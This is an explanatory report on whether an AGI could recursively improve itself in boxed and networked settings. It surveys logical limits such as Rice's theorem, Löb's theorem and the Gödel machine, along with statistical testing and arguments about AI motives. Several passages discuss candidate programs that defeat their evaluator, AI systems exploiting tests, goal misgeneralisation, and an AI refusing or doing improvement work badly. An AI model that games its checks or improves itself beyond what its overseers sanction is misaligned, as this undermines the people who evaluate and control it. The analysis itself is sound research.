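# Whether an AGI could recursively improve itself in boxed and networked settings

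## The question, the terms and the settings

Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-improvement in which earlier gains help produce later ones. For example, an AI system becomes better at designing AI systems, then uses that ability to improve itself further. The idea dates from the late 1950s and usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether an AGI could improve itself in this way, and the answer may depend on where it runs. A system in a boxed setting has no network access, though its machine may hold data, software tools and spare computing power. A system in a networked setting has internet access, which may let it reach new data, rented computers, people and other AI systems.

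### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a machine that is good enough can start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then one at the level of "the baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

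Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version of the argument that people now quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

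Most of Good's argument is close to true by definition. If people designed the machine, and the machine designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. But Good compares the machine with any one person, while thousands of people build a leading AI system, so the machine would have to outdo the whole organisation. The last step of the argument is the weak point, because the new machine may be only slightly better, and it may not be able to improve on itself by as large a margin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later recast Good's paragraph as a problem about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gets by using its gains to improve itself further.

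Yudkowsky also proposed the best-known engineering version of the idea, the seed AI, which is designed to understand and rewrite its own code, starting from modest ability. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the online forum's encyclopedia, describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its source code without human intervention until it reaches human level or beyond. Yudkowsky described a more gradual process. At first the programmers do nearly all the work, and the AI can improve only small parts of itself for which they have supplied a clear measure of performance. The AI takes on more of the work as its understanding grows.

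Yudkowsky contrasted seed AI with human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so culture has grown faster and faster, but the brains that do the learning have stayed much the same. In a seed AI, the learner would change too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that traces this history, similarly emphasizes that Yudkowsky added the requirement that self-improvement expand a system's capacity to improve, not only its scores on tasks.

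### Improvement, self-improvement and recursion

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes improvement, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. An agent improves when it becomes better at consistently reaching some goal, whoever makes the change. It self-improves when it makes the change itself. Recursive self-improvement is a series of self-improvements in which the agent uses the results of earlier ones to make later ones. Turchin adds "meta-improving", a gain in the agent's ability to improve itself, and treats it as a special case of recursive self-improvement.

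A program can improve itself without being recursively self-improving. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy imagines a program that makes source code run faster being applied to its own source. The first application might make it perhaps 20% faster and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more. The program becomes faster but no better at finding optimisations, so it soon runs out of them. Yampolskiy also doesn't count a system as recursively self-improving if it merely acquires more memory of a type it already has. It would have to engineer a faster type.

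A formula makes the difference exact. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback on how well it does, and I is the "improver", the machinery that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The subscript k counts the rounds. If I stays the same throughout, a fixed procedure is simply running many times. Recursion requires that I change as well, and for the better. This is a separate achievement from getting more capable in general, as Liu and colleagues stress: a system may become a much better translator from Greek while its ability to design a training experiment stays where it was. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reduces the matter to a usable test, namely whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

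AI companies and the press now often use the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. These definitions are based on autonomy, while Turchin's is based on compounding, and either can occur without the other. Each model might speed up work on the next even if a company's staff choose every research goal, and a system might train its successor without help but produce one that is no more capable. Below, "recursive self-improvement" always means compounding, and the amount of human help is treated separately in each case.

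### What can change

An AI system has several parts that it, or people working with it, could improve:

- The scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that make it an agent. It is ordinary text and code, and a system can edit it in minutes.
- The weights: the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and in which most of its abilities lie.
- The training code, together with the choice of training data and the design of the network.
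- The evaluator: whatever decides whether a change counts as an improvement, such as a test suite, a judge model or a person.
- The hardware, either more of it or a better kind.
- The whole system at once, through a successor: a changed or newly trained version that replaces or joins the system that made it.

Software-only improvement means better algorithms, code or training on a fixed stock of hardware. A system that cannot get new chips is limited to this kind of improvement. Turchin's rough guess is that specialised chips could bring a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but getting them would require money, access to a chip factory and at least a month.

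Yudkowsky's picture of a seed AI suits a program with readable parts, where an AI with some skill at programming can look at a part, work out what it is for and write a better one. The leading systems today, however, are neural networks. Nobody wrote their weights, which can number in the trillions, and nobody can read most of them. The code around the weights is short and contains little of the skill. Sceptics conclude that a network has no faulty line to find and fix. To know which way to move a weight, a system needs the examples and measure of error that training supplies, and the compute (computing power) to process them. A new large model therefore requires a long and expensive training run, whereas a seed AI would only need to edit its code.

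The reply is that self-improvement does not require an AI to edit its weights by hand. An AI that is a good machine-learning engineer can improve the training code, as human engineers do, and the next training run then produces better weights. On this reading, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds already in Good's work, the feedback runs through the development of the technology and can involve a mixture of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, includes the case where a model only selects or writes better training data for the next one. The idea of a network that modifies its own weights is also coherent. Yampolskiy credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with networks that inspect and change their own rule for changing weights, and Sepp Hochreiter with a working network, in 2001, that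 learned an excellent learning algorithm. That algorithm worked for quadratic functions, which is very far from general intelligence.

The sceptics are right that an AGI would not improve itself simply by editing a few of its own files. Their argument concerns how much compute and time each cycle of improvement takes, and it does not show that the cycle is impossible. A system that has to retrain to improve uses compute every time, so a fixed stock of hardware limits it far more tightly than it would limit a program that only had to edit files.

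The word "self" remains somewhat awkward. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the self is when AI agents write code to train a different model towards goals that people chose. The sensible unit is the line of successors. If an improvement to one member helps to produce the next, the process is recursive, even though no single program has rewritten itself.

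### What "possible" could mean

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is possible are often arguing about different claims. Yampolskiy distinguished between software that can fundamentally improve itself once, many times, and infinitely many times. Once compounding is considered, three claims need to be treated separately.

*Some improvement* means that the system can make itself better at least a few times, with earlier gains helping later ones. The gains may still fade quickly. For example, if the first round adds 10 points on some scale and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20.

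*Sustained compounding* means that gains keep producing further gains, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a threshold in the whole research process, which a system crosses when an increase in its research ability produces enough extra progress to outweigh that difficulty. Crossing it can have a large effect even if growth eventually stops. For example, if ability grows by 10% a round, it multiplies almost 14,000-fold in a hundred rounds.

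*Improvement without limit* means that the system eventually passes every level of ability. In 1962, Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence unlikely but possible. Improvement without limit can still be slow. If successive rounds add 1 point, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total eventually passes every number, but after a million rounds it is only about 14. Improvement can also compound for years and then level off, as Genewein and colleagues expect of growth in finite systems generally. So even a sound proof that improvement must stop somewhere would not show whether it stops just above human ability or far beyond it.

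The phrase "in different environments" is also ambiguous, because it could mean *some* environments or *all* of them. One working case, even a generously equipped one, is enough to show that an AGI could improve itself in some environments. The claim about all environments must hold even for a machine with no spare memory and for a world in which no experiment ever gives a useful result, and a single counterexample would refute it. "Environment" can refer either to the place where the system improves itself or to the tasks on which the improved version has to do better. A system might improve itself inside one data centre without becoming better at every task.

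This report asks whether an AGI *could* improve itself, which is a separate question from whether it *would*. Good noted in 1962 that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Turchin lists three conditions for a seed AI to start. It must have a model of itself, have access to its own source code and understand it, and conclude that its goal requires self-improvement. Only the last condition concerns motive, and an AGI could fail to meet it while having every ability it needed. A system that does not improve itself in a test may therefore still be able to. In current practice, a person usually settles the question of motive by giving the system an improvement task and starting the run.

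### Four settings

"Boxed" can describe anything from an isolated laptop to a data center disconnected from outside networks. Four settings are enough to distinguish the claims.

| Setting | Hardware | What the system can draw on after it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sealed machine | Fixed | Only what it already holds; no new input |
| Equipped sealed machine | Fixed | Proof checkers, test suites and simulators on the machine; nothing from outside |
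| Supplied data centre | People can add more | Data and compute that people bring in; no network |
| Networked system | Its own, plus any it can rent | Internet data and services, people, other AI systems |

Every system except the networked one is boxed. The bare and equipped machines differ less than the table suggests, because a basic proof checker is a fairly small program that an AGI could presumably write. But it could write an accurate simulator of chemical reactions only if it had the necessary facts about chemistry from the start. The supplied data centre resembles the inside of a present-day AI company without the internet connection, and its operators may judge results as well as deliver data.

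In 2015, Yampolskiy left open whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system or whether it needs the internet, people or other AI agents. He also raised the possibility that outside information affects only how fast it happens.

### Why "better" needs an evaluator

Every setting must include some way to distinguish improvements from other changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself, where some evaluator determines what counts as "better". Without an evaluator, a system can keep modifying itself, but neither it nor anyone else can tell whether it is improving.

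Improvement is hard to define partly because ability has no single scale. Turchin compares an AI that reliably solves moderately hard problems with one that solves harder problems but sometimes fails badly. The first is the better choice for driving a car, but the second may be the better scientist, so whether changing from one to the other is an improvement depends on the job.

Measuring a small improvement can take a lot of compute even when the goal is clear. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% gain in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, about a day's work for a home computer, and gives 5,050 wins against 4,950 losses as an example. That result is too close to rule out luck. If no games are drawn, a new version no stronger than the old one would score at least that well about one time in six. Reaching two standard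 deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck, would take some 40,000 games. A system that improves itself in many small steps has to run tests like this at each step, using compute that it also needs for finding the next improvement. Chess at least has rules that settle who won, but a system that passes human ability in research may have no benchmark left to measure itself against. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of a good evaluator at that level among the things that could make self-improvement stall or degenerate.

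Evaluators also differ in how much we can trust them. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" if its approvals come with a guarantee, like those of a proof checker, and a "judge" if they do not, like those of a language model that grades answers. The guarantee covers only the stated property. A proof checker can certify that a new sorting routine always returns the same list as the old one in fewer steps, but it cannot certify that a successor is more intelligent until someone defines "more intelligent" in a form it can check.

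## Can a program verify and trust a better version of itself?

People can define "better than the current version" exactly, for instance as a higher score on a fixed set of tasks, but a program may be unable to check whether a new version meets that definition. Since the 1930s, logicians have proved that no general method can answer certain exact questions about programs. These theorems limit what a system can guarantee about its successor, not how good the successor can be, though sceptics sometimes cite them as evidence that a machine cannot improve itself.

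### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H did. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

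D needs a copy of its own code, and the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it can have one. A programmer can write any program as if it had access to its own source code. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text.

Self-description also answers an older worry, that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace this worry to John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s why machines seem to make simpler devices while organisms have offspring as complex as themselves. His solution was a machine that carries a description of itself. He argued that above some critical size, such a machine can build one more complex than itself. A parent program can therefore write a more capable child, but knowing that it has done so is harder.

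In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text looks. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, one property is "outputs 1 when given the input 0". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, outputs 1. The new program has the property exactly when P halts, so a program that could always detect the property would also solve the halting problem.

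If we hold the current version constant, "scores higher than the current version" is a property of this kind, so no program can correctly sort every possible successor into better and not better. But the theorem doesn't rule out correctly judging particular successors. A two-line program that prints 1 and stops is easy to reason about, and programmers deliberately write larger software that they can reason about too. A self-improving system can likewise limit itself to successors it can reason about, because it chooses which ones to consider.

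### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this reasoning to systems that propose and test changes to themselves. Their evaluator, which they call a gate, is a program that takes the current version p and a candidate q and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that are better than p, and complete if it accepts all of them. Their main example uses a deliberately simple measure of ability. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when it never stops.

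Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The troublesome candidate q works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem gives q access to its own code, and q always finishes because the gate does. Every gate therefore wrongly judges at least one candidate.

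The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as success rate on a benchmark or expected reward in an environment, provided that programs can get at least two different scores. Moser and colleagues concede that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate program that uses the evaluator's verdict to defeat the evaluator, much as AI systems in practice sometimes exploit their tests instead of doing the task.

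Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This task is less demanding than judging every candidate correctly. In their proof, the generator puts a special candidate first and fills the rest of the list with copies of p. The special candidate runs the search program, then outputs 0 if the search has chosen it and 1 if not. If the search chooses the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. A copy of p is not an improvement either. If the search returns nothing, the special candidate outputs 1, so the search has missed a real improvement.

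Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict on every pair with probability at least two-thirds. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of flips, add up the probabilities and return the likelier verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Adding more AI reviewers fails for a similar reason, since a single program can simulate all of them.

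Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from building the bad candidate on purpose, but that candidate still exists, so the general guarantee still fails. Moser and colleagues consider this a weak defence because a proposer can learn to predict a gate from its past verdicts. It is more useful in a working system than the theorem suggests, because such a system has to check only the candidates that something proposes, and a candidate must contain or predict the gate to defeat it in this way.

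The theorems assume that the gate is a program, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person. This gives no reason to think that people judge successors better than programs do, and if a computer could reproduce a person's judgement, the theorems would cover that judgement too.

### What time limits restore

Real tests have time limits, which change what can be proved. If there are limits on the number of candidates, the time spent generating each one, and the steps each can take to answer, a gate can run them all and return the first whose timed score is higher than the current version's. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, accepts only a candidate that raises the timed score, and finds one whenever one exists within its limits. They checked this theorem and the two impossibility theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

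The troublesome candidate is harmless here because it would have to run the entire gate inside itself. The gate takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The designer can set the limits as high as they like and raise them from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Any evaluator on a physical computer has to stop at some point, so an AGI's evaluator would be the kind for which guarantees exist, whether the AGI was boxed or networked. The evaluation can still require too much computation to be feasible. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment by computing the average reward over every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each step and 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories. A practical evaluator would evaluate only a small sample of them and accept some uncertainty.

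A guarantee about the timed score also doesn't cover what happens after the deadline. Moser and colleagues use a chain of programs to show how far the timed score can diverge from the eventual results. With six tasks, for example, the first version solves all six correctly but too slowly to count. Each update speeds up one of the slow successes and turns another into a failure.

| Version | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Timed score | True score |
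|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the timed score rises from 0 to 3, even though the true score, which counts every task the program would eventually solve, falls from 6 to 3. The last version is still the best for a user who needs answers by the deadline. The fall in the true score involves no deception or self-reference. A test with a longer time limit would reveal it immediately, so Moser and colleagues recommend re-testing with a larger budget from time to time. Their example proves that such drift is possible, but not that it is common.

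### The Gödel machine

A more cautious system would accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a complete self-improving system on this principle. The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function, a formula for expected future reward that takes the cost of computing into account. The machine then works like this:

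1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or record an observed part of the machine's memory as a theorem. No instruction lets them add an invalid step.
2. These programs also write candidate rewrites of the machine's software.
3. A checking routine looks for a "target theorem", which states that carrying out the current rewrite has higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
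4. When the routine finds one in time, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs in proportion to their probability under an initial weighting that favours short ones. In phase i, a program with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Because each program's steps are limited in every phase, one that would run forever can't hold up the others.

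Schmidhuber proved in his optimality theorem that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite a Gödel machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. If the machine leaves its software as it is, the search continues, so the utility of waiting already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also proves that waiting is not worthwhile. The comparison includes the rewrite's effects on later self-modifications too, so the machine could improve its ability to improve, with a proof at each step.

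The theorem is weaker than Schmidhuber's phrase "globally optimal" suggests. The rewrite is better than letting the current searcher continue, but it need not be the best possible program. Consistent axioms are also not enough in practice, because they can still be false about the hardware or the world. Nor does the theorem guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful. Schmidhuber gives an easy case, in which doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher clearly saves more time than the change takes, but he also points out that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem.

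Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements. This follows from the halting problem. Under the tiny score, let q be a program that plainly outputs 1. Then q improves on p exactly when p never outputs 1. A computer can list every pair of programs that the proof checker would ever accept by working through all possible proofs one at a time. If the list contained every real improvement, we could always find out whether p outputs 1 by running p while watching the list for the pair (p, q), because either p would output 1 or the pair would appear. No program can settle that question for every p, so the list must leave out some improvements. If it left out only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand to make a complete list, which is impossible, so it must leave out infinitely many.

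A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept infinitely many others. In this example, it can accept q as the successor to every p that visibly outputs 0. Schmidhuber similarly notes that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Schmidhuber's other defence is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people could not do much about it either. This is less convincing, because people constantly adopt unproved improvements after trying them and finding that they work. For a large neural network, nobody knows how to prove that one set of weights will produce better research than another, so a strict Gödel machine could not adopt most of the improvements that AI developers now make. Zhang and colleagues report that working self-improving systems, several of them named after the Gödel machine,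 have replaced its proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

### The Löbian obstacle

A parent that insists on proof faces a further difficulty when its child also reasons by proof. Suppose that both act only when a formal system S proves that the action is good. The parent cannot examine the child's future actions one by one, because the child is built to find actions the parent would not have found. The parent therefore needs a general argument: the child will act only if S proves that the action is good, and whatever S proves to be good is good, so the child's actions will be good. The difficulty is in the second premise, because S would have to prove that its own proofs of goodness are correct.

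In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about such self-trust. If S proves the statement "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S already proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if S proves L, then φ". Suppose that S trusts itself about φ. In outline, S can then reason as follows:

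1. Assume that S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then φ", because that is what L amounts to.
2. S can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "S proves L".
3. From these two results S proves φ, and by self-trust φ is true.
4. So if S proves L, then φ. But this is L itself, which S has now proved.
5. S can verify that it has proved L, and φ follows.

The argument holds for any sentence φ. If S trusted itself about every sentence, it would prove that 0 = 1. Limiting the trust to sentences of the form "this action is good" does not help, because S would then prove that every action is good.

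Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates this with a machine that programs an assistant to reason in the machine's own formal system and to raise an alert when it has proved a certain sentence. When the alert arrives, the machine cannot conclude that the sentence is true, even if it knows for certain that the assistant reasons correctly within the system. It would need the proof, which might be astronomically long even if a short argument shows that it exists. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same defect in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, which become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning.

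The obstacle depends on several assumptions. The agent must reason in one consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. The child must use a system at least as strong. Most importantly, the parent must require a proof that the child's reasoning is sound in general. Many improvements don't need such a proof. For example, a parent could prove that a faster child gives the same answers as the parent on every input, without proving that those answers are right. Today's neural networks and the engineers who train them also don't require a soundness proof before adopting a new version.

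### Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger logic than the child. A parent that reasons in S, with the added axiom that S is sound, can trust a child that reasons in S alone. But that child can fully trust only a grandchild with a still weaker logic. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, which is a drawback for a system meant to improve itself.

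Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore looked for agents that "tile", meaning that they can keep approving successors of the same kind, as identical tiles cover a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013. One technique, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels of trust unspecified, so that parent and child can use the same system. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong discussion, an agent that uses this technique can always tile, and the system can prove that it can. Weaver proposes another logical repair, adding to arithmetic a predicate for what one may properly assert. He shows that such a system, if it is sound about arithmetic, effectively verifies its own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics of knowledge and belief that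 also avoid the obstacle.

MIRI calls the wider subject Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It is the problem of reasoning reliably about a future version of oneself that is too clever to predict, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a technical paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Standard decision theory is of little use here because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such an agent could trust its future self only by knowing in advance exactly what that self would do. The same work notes that results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action above some threshold rather than looking for the best one.

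Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that merely expects its successor to do well may avoid the contradiction. In their model, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these agents never strictly prefer a self-modifying action.

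Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. One excludes coordination failures between versions of the same agent. Suppose an agent has to choose red or green twice, and someone wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that optimises each choice separately may pick red both times because it expects its other self to pick red, and it would then gain by rewriting itself to pick green. Another assumption is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. A third is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

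These results matter less for recursive self-improvement than they may seem to, because they show when an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, not how it could become more capable. The model treats two policies with the same outward behaviour as equally good, so it leaves out the benefits of more efficient computation. It does suggest that the Löbian obstacle comes from demanding proof, and that an agent that accepts less than proof need not face it. Demski and colleagues expect some limits to remain for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time.

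### Testing instead of proving

A parent that tests its child does not need to understand it. A chess program can find out that its successor is stronger by losing to it, without following any of the successor's plans. The drawback is the number of games, as the earlier chess example showed. The general rule for putting a new version two standard errors above chance, if no games are drawn, is

n = 1 / d²

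where n is the number of games and d is the new version's advantage over an even score, written as a fraction. An advantage of 5 percentage points takes 400 games to detect, 1 point takes 10,000 and a tenth of a point takes a million. Even then, a version with exactly that advantage would pass only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push its score below the threshold as above it. To raise the chance to about 98%, the parent needs four times as many games, or 160,000 for a version that wins 50.5% of them.

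Testing also passes some candidates that are no better. A threshold of two standard errors passes about 2.3% of them, so a system that tries 1,000 worthless changes will accept about 23. It can reduce that number by re-testing the accepted changes on fresh games.

A system can improve steadily even if its test for accepting changes is sometimes wrong. Suppose 90% of the changes it accepts add one point to its ability and the other 10% take one away. After 100 changes it will have gained 80 points on average, even though no single change was guaranteed to help. This works only if the mistakes are small or reversible, which saving a copy of the old version helps ensure, and if the test measures the ability people care about.

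This is consistent with the theorem about randomised gates. Moser and colleagues rule out a gate that has a low error rate on every pair of programs, however slight the difference between them and however contrived the candidate. A statistical test has a low error rate only when the difference exceeds some margin and the test games resemble later use. A proof covers every case of the stated property, including cases that nobody thought to test. Proof therefore works well for showing that a faster piece of code never alters a result, but developers at present have only tests for showing that a retrained network has become a better scientist.

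Those tests take more computing as the tasks get longer. If one trial is a research project that takes a month of computing, nobody will run 10,000 of them. By the same rule, 25 trials are enough to detect an advantage of 20 points, so the system could still recognise large improvements. It would miss small ones, even though many small gains can add up to a large one.

### Would an AI build a successor that it could not trust?

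In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib accepts that self-improvement may be technically possible, and even easy. But Salib argues that an AI that cannot ensure its successor shares its goals has a reason not to build one, just as people have a reason not to build AI systems more capable than themselves.

Salib imagines an AI that is trained with rewards for making paper clips and could build a more capable version of itself. If it copies its objective into the successor, and that objective credits each system only for clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. The AI could instead give both systems a shared objective. But training can instil a goal that merely accompanies the rewarded one, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce.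 When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, while its successor comes to value casting it. The successor would then be a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI cannot simply copy its real goals across, because they are spread through billions of weights that it cannot interpret.

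Salib argues that whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and making a successor share its goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Salib infers that AI systems will probably acquire the abilities in that order, so when they first became able to improve themselves, they would already recognise the risk but not yet be able to avoid it. Salib therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

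Much self-improvement does not involve handing control to an untrusted successor. An AGI could speed up its code, write better tools, collect knowledge, move to faster hardware or train narrow systems for particular jobs. It could prove that some of these changes leave its behaviour the same, and others are small enough to test and undo. The gains could also help it build a successor that shares its goals, which is a harder problem. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively safe, but argues that a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities and that even exact copies might become rivals. These risks are real, but an agent could reasonably accept a small risk for a large benefit.

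Salib's premise might also stop being true. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI made by today's methods might work out how to build a far more comprehensible one. An AI that could read its own goals would not face the difficulty Salib relies on. The page also argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

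Salib's argument applies only to an AI that decides for itself whether to self-improve. Salib sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals and that people use as tools for improving AI. When people order the improvement and decide whether to adopt the result, an AI's reasons for holding back matter only if they lead it to refuse or do the work badly.

### Guarantees, improvement and network access

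None of these theorems rules out self-improvement. Rice's theorem and the work of Moser and colleagues rule out an evaluator that always finishes and never errs on any possible program. Löb's theorem rules out a blanket proof of one's own soundness. To conclude from either result that a system cannot improve itself, we would have to assume that it may change only with the guarantee that result rules out. A designer could impose that rule, but logic doesn't require it. Even the strict rule of the Gödel machine permits any improvement that the machine can prove in the time it has. The theorems also don't settle whether improvements compound, since a system with a perfect evaluator could still run out of good changes to test.

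Limits that hold for every program also hold for a networked AGI, because one computer with the same inputs and enough time and memory can compute whatever a thousand connected computers can. But a network connection can supply better evidence about a new version. Rented computers allow longer time limits and more test games, websites provide tasks that the system did not write, and people can judge the results. Operators can also bring all of these into a supplied data centre that has no network connection, though perhaps in smaller amounts.

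How much isolation limits a machine's ability to verify its successor depends on what the successor has to be better at. With a proof checker and the rules of chess, a sealed machine can verify faster code or stronger play just as well as a networked system with the same computing power can. If the successor has to be better at designing medicines, the sealed machine can test it only against the information about chemistry and biology it already has.

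## What a system can learn without new information from outside

Isolation may limit what a machine can learn, as well as what it can verify. Theorems support the claim that a sealed machine cannot gain information about the outside world through computation alone. Sceptics conclude that such a machine cannot make itself more intelligent, but this does not follow, because the machine may be using very little of the information it already has.

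### Why computation cannot add facts about the world

Suppose someone outside a sealed machine has tossed a fair coin. Call the result M. The machine holds one record of it, X, from a witness who is wrong 10% of the time, and it computes something from that record, Y. The mutual information between M and X, written I(M; X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about M on average. A perfect record would give 1 bit, and this witness gives about 0.53. The data-processing inequality states that

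I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

whenever M can affect Y only through X. If the machine copies the record and makes mistakes 10% of the time, the copy carries only about 0.32 bits. If it studies the record flawlessly for a thousand years, it still has no more than 0.53. A brilliant successor with the same record would do no better.

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) applies the inequality to machine learning. Here M is the process that generated the data, X is the data, and Y is the trained model. The model cannot contain more information about the process than the data do, provided that M influences Y only through X. A sealed machine meets this condition for everything that happens after it is sealed. A networked system breaks the condition each time it looks something up, and the operators of a supplied data centre break it when they bring in new measurements.

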